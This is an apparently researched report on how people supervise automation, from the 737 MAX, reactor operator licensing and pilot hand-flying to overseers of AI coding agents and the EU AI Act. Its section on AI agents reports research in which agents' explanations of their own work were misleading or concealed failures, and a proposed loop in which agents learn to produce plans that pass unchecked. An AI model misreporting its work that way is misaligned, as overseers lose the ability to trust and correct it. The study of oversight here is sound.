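Automation that corrects people is dangerous when its own information is wrong. On Boeing's 737 MAX, software pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling, and it relied on only one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and it kept pushing the nose down as the pilots pulled up. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the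 motor that was moving the tail surface and landed safely. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals, so the crews of both Indonesian flights had to work out within minutes that a system they had never heard of was wrong, which is a severe case of premise 2.

### Checking and doing

Some supervision takes less skill than doing the work because the result is easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but someone who could never have found them can confirm that they are 83 and 97 with a single multiplication. Similarly, a laboratory technician can test a finished batch of a chemical before it is sold without knowing how to run the plant that made it.

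A less skilled supervisor is enough when a test can settle the question and there is time to run it before the result does any harm. Premise 2 is then much weaker, since the supervisor doesn't have to match the machine's judgement. An autopilot's descent meets neither condition. The pilot has to decide on the way down whether the aircraft will level off properly, and the only conclusive test is to wait and see whether it does. The Qantas 32 crew were in between. They had time to question the computer's landing calculation, but could only find out whether it was right by landing.

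Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish time-critical decisions, such as those in overseeing automated vehicles, from deliberative ones, such as those in medicine or the courts. They also distinguish overseeing single outputs in real time from looking for patterns in days or weeks of results. Someone looking for patterns doesn't need better judgment than the computer on any one decision. But this kind of checking finds errors after they have happened, so it protects only later cases. They propose this framework but don't test whether it improves oversight.

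### People who oversee AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running software. Their work looks easy for a supervisor to check, because people can usually test new code before using it, and a failed test does no damage.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check a coding agent's work. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each had an agent write the code for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the code contained a fault that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions, and participants could keep testing until they were satisfied.

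They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks. But they produced evidence that could have exposed the fault in only 35 cases, and in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the fault, and neither did testing a cancelled charge. It took skill to think of testing a charge followed by an equal refund, but the test was easy to run, and anyone who ran it could see the fault because the balance should have been zero.

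Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest that an overseer needs to understand the underlying work, but they don't establish that overseeing takes more skill than programming, because nobody wrote the same functions without the agent.

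Participants also seemed to relax quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence at most. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so 39% is not a general figure for how well people oversee agents.

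Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the much broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper has no experiment of its own. It draws on Bainbridge, on studies of skill loss with other kinds of automation, and on developers' accounts of growing tired of approving an agent's requests. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve plans that read smoothly, developers train the next agent on those approvals, and the new agent produces plans that are even easier to approve without checking. Each step is plausible, but they don't present measurements of the whole loop. Dissanayake and colleagues studied each person in a single session, so they didn't test whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it over months either.

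To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. This is a good argument about an agent that can delete files or send money, but a weaker one about an agent whose work stays in draft until somebody has tested it.

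Their proposal to plant known errors in an agent's output, to see whether the overseer catches them, conflicts with Bainbridge's warning that operators who met artificial failures would stop trusting the system. Both may be right in their own setting. A programmer who trusts an agent a little less will probably test its code more, but a plant operator who distrusts a safety system may switch it off when it is working.

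| Feature of real-time control | Does it apply to overseeing AI agents? |
|---|---|
| The person starts without a current picture of the work | Yes, because someone who didn't write the code has to work out what it does |
| A run of successes makes people check less | Probably, though the direct evidence is thin |
| Lack of practice erodes skill | Plausibly, but there are no long-term measurements yet |
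| The person has only seconds to act | Only for actions that take effect at once, such as a payment |
| The process keeps changing while the person thinks | Often not, since people can pause an agent or let it work on a copy |
| The person needs hand-eye control | No |

Agents also pose a problem that valves and autopilots mostly don't, because agents explain their own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which these explanations were misleading or concealed a failure. An overseer who reads the explanation instead of testing the result may feel well informed without having checked anything. Agents can also produce far more output than anyone has time to read, and pausing them doesn't shorten it.

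### Safer overall with a weaker supervisor

A system can become safer while its supervisors become less able to manage without it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) shows this with an economic model of an organisation whose staff and software both check for errors. In the model, better software makes human skill less valuable while the software works, so the organisation pays for less practice.

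| Errors detected in the model | Least informative checker | Most informative checker |
|---|---|---|
| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |

These figures are outputs of a model, not observations. If they are right, the better checker still catches more errors overall unless it is unavailable at least about 19% of the time. The 19% figure assumes that detection never recovers during a failure, though in the model staff start rebuilding their skill at once. An organisation that cares about the average should therefore choose the better checker. If a single undetected error could be catastrophic, the organisation may have to pay for practice that looks wasteful on most days.

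People often cite airline safety to make the same point about real pilots. Fatal accidents have become much rarer over decades in which pilots have flown less by hand, so other improvements must have outweighed any loss of skill. Airbus's published statistics group airliners into generations by cockpit technology, and the newer generations have had lower fatal accident rates.

But these records can't isolate the effect of automation, because much else changed at the same time. Besides the better equipment and training that Strauch credits, aircraft gained warnings of high ground and other traffic, and air traffic control and weather forecasts improved. Older aircraft often end up with poorer airlines, or in countries with weaker oversight, which makes the old cockpits look worse than they are. There is also no comparison group of modern airliners that crews fly entirely by hand, because the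 rules require automatic altitude control at the altitudes where most jets cruise.

Accidents are now so rare that even a large difference in accident rates would be hard to detect. Suppose airlines with one policy on hand-flying have one fatal accident in every 10 million flights, and airlines with another have two. After each group has made 50 million flights, roughly five years of US airline traffic, the expected totals are five and ten. If the two policies were equally safe, chance alone would split 15 accidents at least that unevenly about 30% of the time.

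A single accident can also change the safety record for reasons unrelated to pilots' use of automation. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people and ending a run of almost 16 years without a major US airline crash.

The safety record of driverless cars raises the same problem. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers in the same areas. If that figure is right, a car with no driver and a remote adviser can be much safer than one with an ordinary driver. But the figure measures the whole system, including the benefit of avoiding drunk, tired or speeding drivers, so it doesn't show how much the advisers contribute or how skilled they need to be.

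An airline could ask half its crews, chosen at random, to fly more approaches by hand, then compare how often each group comes in too fast or too high. Both happen often enough to measure. The airline would still have to test both groups in a simulator to find out how they cope when the automation fails.

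## Choosing, training and licensing supervisors

When a supervisor still has to take over from automation, regulators differ widely on who may do the job and how to prepare them. A US reactor operator has to pass an operating test every year, while a motorist can supervise an automated car with an ordinary driving licence.

| Supervisor | Main requirement | Compared with manual operation |
|---|---|---|
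| US reactor operator | Examination, yearly operating test, minimum number of shifts | Manual skill plus knowledge of the automatic systems |
| US shift technical advisor | Technical degree or engineer's licence, training in accidents | Different skill: diagnosis without control |
| Airline pilot | Full manual skill plus management of the automation | Additional kinds of skill |
| Test driver of a prototype automated car | Experience, a good record and special training | More than ordinary driving |
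| German technical supervisor of driverless cars | Technical qualification and a driving licence | Different skill: mostly technical judgement |
| Driver of a Level 1 or 2 car | Ordinary driving licence | Nothing beyond it |
| Overseer of high-risk AI in the EU | "Necessary" competence, training and authority | Not specified |

These rules are only indirect evidence of how much skill supervision takes, because they also reflect how much harm a mistake could do, who would pay for the training, and what a regulator can enforce.

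### Reactor operators

Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each operator for one particular plant. Candidates take a written examination on reactor physics and on the signals, failure modes and manual features of the automatic systems. In the operating test, they must interpret alarms and instruments and control the plant in normal and emergency conditions. They must also have made at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or reactivity, at the plant or in a simulator.

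The NRC wants people who can run the plant by hand and who also understand the automation that usually runs it. This fits the claim that supervisors need additional kinds of skill, but it doesn't show that they need more manual skill, because there is no licence for a plant without automation to compare theirs with.

Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under a licensed operator's direction before resuming their duties. A shift counts even if nothing goes wrong, so this rule mainly keeps operators familiar with the plant.

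Retraining does more to prepare operators to take over from automation. Under the standard programme, they practise controlling the feedwater or steam generators manually during start-up and shutdown every year, among other events. The yearly practice also covers losses of coolant and the behaviour of coolant at its boiling point, which the crew at Three Mile Island misinterpreted. Every two years, operators practise handling a malfunction of an automatic control system. A plant can use its own programme instead if it is based on a systematic analysis of the job and the NRC approves it.

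### The shift technical advisor

After Three Mile Island, the NRC required every nuclear plant to have a shift technical advisor on each shift by 1 January 1980, mainly to diagnose problems (Doane, 2021, *Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design*). The advisor needed a degree in science or engineering, or the equivalent, and training in how the plant behaves in accidents. The original guidance gave the advisor no part in handling the controls or commanding the crew.

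If two people split the supervisor's job, neither has to be an expert in everything. Someone who isn't busy with the controls may also notice sooner that the evidence no longer fits the crew's explanation.

The NRC meant the advisor's role to be temporary, until operators were better qualified and control rooms better designed. Both improved, but the NRC kept the role. In 1985 it let plants give the job to a licensed senior operator with the right technical background, and said it preferred this arrangement. Such a person knows the plant better but is probably less independent, since they may also be in charge of the crew. In 1989 the NRC considered requiring all senior operators to have a degree, but decided only to encourage it.

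By then the NRC considered the advisor a worthwhile addition, but this was a judgement rather than a measured effect. Every plant had to have an advisor, so there were no plants without one for comparison.

The NRC's staff agreed that plants using NuScale's small reactors, where a crew of three can run up to 12 reactors, don't need a shift technical advisor. Operators don't have to do anything in the accidents the design must withstand, because automatic actions keep each reactor safe for at least 72 hours. Displays continuously track the safety functions that an advisor would otherwise check, and direct the crew to procedures they can follow from symptoms, without diagnosing the cause. The NRC's staff saw crews interpret these displays accurately in validation tests, although such tests can include only events that somebody has thought of.

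New US rules for advanced reactors, finalised in March 2026, extend this reasoning. According to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), operators can work under a general licence at certain plants that don't rely on people for their core safety functions. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires them to practise at the controls or in a simulator and to pass examinations. But the plant's owner proposes how often to re-examine them, subject to NRC approval.

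Plants licensed under the new rules must still have an engineering expert available for situations that the crew's procedures and training don't cover. NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026) tells reviewers to check how quickly this person could respond and what plant information they could see. The expert may be off site, and someone who joins by telephone starts with almost no knowledge of the plant's current state. This matters little if the plant can go three days without help, but a great deal if it needs help within ten minutes.

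### Airline pilots

Aviation regulators expect pilots to keep their manual skill and manage the automation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) holds each pilot, including one who is only monitoring, responsible for being "fully capable" of flying the aircraft by hand. It also advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for hand-flying on normal flights. But this guidance is not legally binding.

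The binding rules mostly concern training and recent experience. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) lists manoeuvres that the agency had recently added to airline training, including stall recovery and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. Gan and Gan note that pilots must also have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement with only a few minutes of hand-flying per flight.

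Beyond this, the FAA relies on encouragement. In a 2017 alert, it urged airlines to let crews occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, after considering the weather, traffic, time of day and crew's experience. A 2013 European bulletin on manual flight training is also only a recommendation.

The FAA advises against hand-flying quotas, such as 10 hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. This is reasonable, because research hasn't established how much practice is enough. But if hand-flying is voluntary, the pilots who are worst at it may be the ones who avoid it. Gan and Gan report that the US Department of Transportation's Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether encouraging hand-flying is working.

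### People who supervise cars

Someone who supervises a prototype automated car usually has to meet a higher standard than an ordinary driver. California's testing rules have long required test drivers to have held a licence for at least three years and to have a good driving record. Their training must include defensive driving and practice in recovering from hazardous situations. SAE's voluntary guidance on road tests, J3018, also covers their training.

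A private motorist can use a Level 1 or 2 system with an ordinary licence, even one obtained the day before. The usual justification for requiring less of motorists than of test drivers is that a prototype is less predictable than a car on sale. However, a car that seldom fails can be harder to supervise than one that often does, so the motorist's task isn't necessarily easier. A company can also monitor its test drivers, limit their hours and dismiss those who look at their phones.

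That doesn't mean every motorist should have to take a test driver's course. The supervisor in Tempe was a professional, and in the experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers hit an object in plain view even though they had been told about the system's limits. A course in vehicle handling probably wouldn't have helped them, though knowing what the system can't detect might help a little more. The EU driving licence directive adopted in 2025 adds driver assistance systems to what learners must study.

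Germany has created a separate job for driverless vehicles, the *technical supervisor*. This person can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes, but doesn't watch the road continuously. The vehicle must be able to reach a safe stop by itself. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a driving licence and a technical qualification in a field such as automotive or electrical engineering. The manufacturer must offer training in how the vehicle works.

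An engineering background may help a supervisor understand a fault message, but it would have been little help to the remote agent in Austin, who only had to recognise a school bus. The German rule probably requires more knowledge than a supervisor needs for some of the job's decisions, and it can't ensure that the supervisor looks carefully at the picture.

### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers some supervisors whose work has not traditionally required a licence. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

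High-risk uses include some hiring and credit decisions, and safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. These two articles largely do not cover cars and aircraft, because separate EU laws regulate them.

The Act doesn't specify whether an overseer must be able to do the work unaided. This flexibility is understandable because checking a credit decision and supervising a power network take different skills. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act also doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could cope if part of the system became unavailable. US reactor rules partly address both gaps by requiring practice and yearly tests.

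Competent supervisors also need a way to use their skill. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. A well-trained overseer who has no time to examine a case is in that position.

Under the 2024 text, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in certain regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Organisations therefore need to check whether the original dates have been amended.

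### Training for faults that nobody has foreseen

Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, which is a problem for all these training requirements. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies as well as specific responses. Trainers can use faults unfamiliar to the trainees, so that trainees practise working out a problem from the available information. She thought it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

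Airline training has often failed to prepare pilots for unexpected emergencies. In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they had to practise regularly: a stall, wind shear near the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. The pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways when the emergencies were presented as they were in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly.

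The pilots knew the procedures but may have lacked practice in recognising when to use them, because a pilot who expects an engine failure in a training session does not have to diagnose it. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a pilot is ready for a real failure.

The obvious remedy is to make training less predictable. In a small simulator study published in 2018, Landman and colleagues found that commercial pilots trained to handle failures in varied, unpredictable scenarios coped better with a new, surprising failure than pilots trained in predictable ones. But airlines also need to test every pilot in the same way, and pilots soon tell each other about surprises that a company reuses.

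Research on process control shows that preparing supervisors for known faults can come at the expense of preparing them for new ones. In *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues trained 40 students on the simulated spacecraft life support system that Sauer and colleagues had used. One group drilled each of five faults five times. The second practised the faults fewer times, focusing alternately on diagnosing them and on keeping the system stable. The third trained like the second, but the instructors also froze the simulation and asked the students what was happening and what to do next.

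All three groups took tests straight after training, two weeks later and six weeks later. Averaging the three tests gives these figures for the time that readings spent outside their safe range:

| Training | Practised faults | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| Drill | 7.9% | 11.2% |
| Alternating emphasis | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| Alternating emphasis plus questions | 10.8% | 10.1% |

On practised faults, drill worked better than the training with questions, but on new faults it worked slightly worse. The results for diagnosis followed the same pattern, although the evidence for accuracy was weak. The headline finding that questions help with new faults rests on a difference in control of only about one percentage point. The group that alternated without questions did best on both kinds of fault, though the overall differences between the groups could be due to chance.

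The questions didn't measurably improve the students' awareness of the situation either, so it is unclear why they would have helped. During the tests, the students also had a manual in front of them that described 16 faults, so a "new" fault was probably one they hadn't rehearsed rather than one nobody had foreseen.

Employers can also select people likely to cope well with new problems. Frank and Kluge, in *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, taught 33 engineering students to run a simulated waste-water plant. Two weeks later the students had to adapt what they had learned to a task they hadn't practised. Those with higher general mental ability did better, but a good memory made no detectable difference. The result gives employers some reason to select supervisors partly for reasoning ability. But the study tested only a few novices, so it is a poor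 basis for rejecting an experienced operator.

Refresher training deals with the simpler problem of forgetting. In a 2014 experiment on a simulated plant, Kluge and Frank found that people retained a start-up procedure better if they practised it or had to demonstrate it again between the initial training and the final test. The study lasted weeks, but a plant operator may go years without using a procedure.

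Refresher training also has to begin before the failure it is meant to prevent. Gan and Gan calculate how much spare skill people need while they wait for training to take effect. If people lose 10% of their remaining skill every month and new training takes four months to have any effect, they must start with about 37% more skill than the minimum to stay above it until then.

### Keeping people in practice

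The alternative to occasional courses is to give supervisors back some of the ordinary work. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found this laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide simulator practice instead.

Temporarily handing an automated task back to people can also make them more attentive. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency study, in which an automatic system monitored the engines. In the first 40 minutes, all the groups were poor at catching faults that the system missed. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for 10 minutes before the automation took over again. Over the rest of the experiment, they caught significantly more of the faults it missed than participants who had never monitored the engines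 themselves.

In the experiment, a temporary return to manual work helped about as much when everyone got it at a fixed time as when only those who had been monitoring badly got it. The benefit lasted for the remaining 40 minutes or so. This is good evidence that manual work restores attention for a while, but the study didn't test whether it preserves skill over months.

Returning the task also gives the person more to do during those 10 minutes, so a designer should avoid doing it in busy periods. An unexpected return is a takeover, with all the difficulties of a late start.

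Practice on real equipment can also cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines DC-8 crashed near New Orleans while its crew were practising a landing with two engines at low power, killing all six people on board and 13 on the ground. Airlines now practise such emergencies in simulators.

Flying a normal approach by hand in good weather is much safer than that, but an airline still has to weigh the risk against the benefit. Suppose it makes a million flights a year, and on one in 100,000 the automation leaves the crew with a serious problem. Suppose also that crews who never practise flying by hand mishandle 10% of these problems, and crews who do practise mishandle 5%. Practice would then prevent one mishandled problem every two years.

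Suppose airline crews practise by flying 100,000 approaches a year by hand, and this practice prevents one serious error every two years. It does more harm than good if flying by hand causes an equally serious error more than once in 200,000 approaches. If better equipment makes the problems that require manual skill ten times rarer, the practice prevents only one serious error every 20 years, and the break-even rate falls to one in 2 million approaches. More reliable automation therefore strengthens the case for practising in a simulator instead of on passenger flights. These figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to measure.

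Live practice also tends to cover the easy conditions. The FAA advises pilots to consider weather, traffic and workload, which is sensible but leads them to practise when the flight least resembles an emergency. The rules on automatic altitude control also largely prevent them from practising at normal cruising altitudes, where the crew of Air France 447 had to take over. Pilots can practise taking over at those altitudes only in a simulator.

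### Showing what the automation is doing

A supervisor who can see what the automation is doing needs less skill to work out that it is failing. At Three Mile Island, a light showed operators what the control system had commanded a valve to do, not the valve's actual position. The new US reactor rules, in eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, require plants to show directly whether such valves are open or closed, and to indicate automatically when someone has bypassed a safety system.

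Displays can help in cars too. In a driving simulator, Seppelt and Lee (2007) tested a display that continuously showed how adaptive cruise control was controlling the distance to the car ahead and the closing speed. When the car needed to brake harder than the cruise control could, drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently, and none of them crashed. In traffic, they also tended to switch the system off before it reached its limits. The display gave them some of the information that drivers get when they control the distance themselves.

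A display can also encourage people to look away. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed some of their 59 simulator drivers an estimate of how well an automated car could drive in snow. Those drivers took over faster when necessary, but they spent more time looking at things other than the road. That trade-off may be worthwhile if the car's estimate is reliable. If the estimate is too high, as it may have been in the Teslas affected by glare, the display could make matters worse.

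A display's effect also depends on whether it describes the problem or gives instructions. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots fly simulated approaches in which ice built up on the aircraft, with a display showing where the ice was, a display showing how to respond, or neither. Pilots with either display did better than those with none when the display was right, but worse when it was wrong, especially if it had given them instructions. The flight director on Air France 447, which showed commands to raise the nose, was a display of the second kind.
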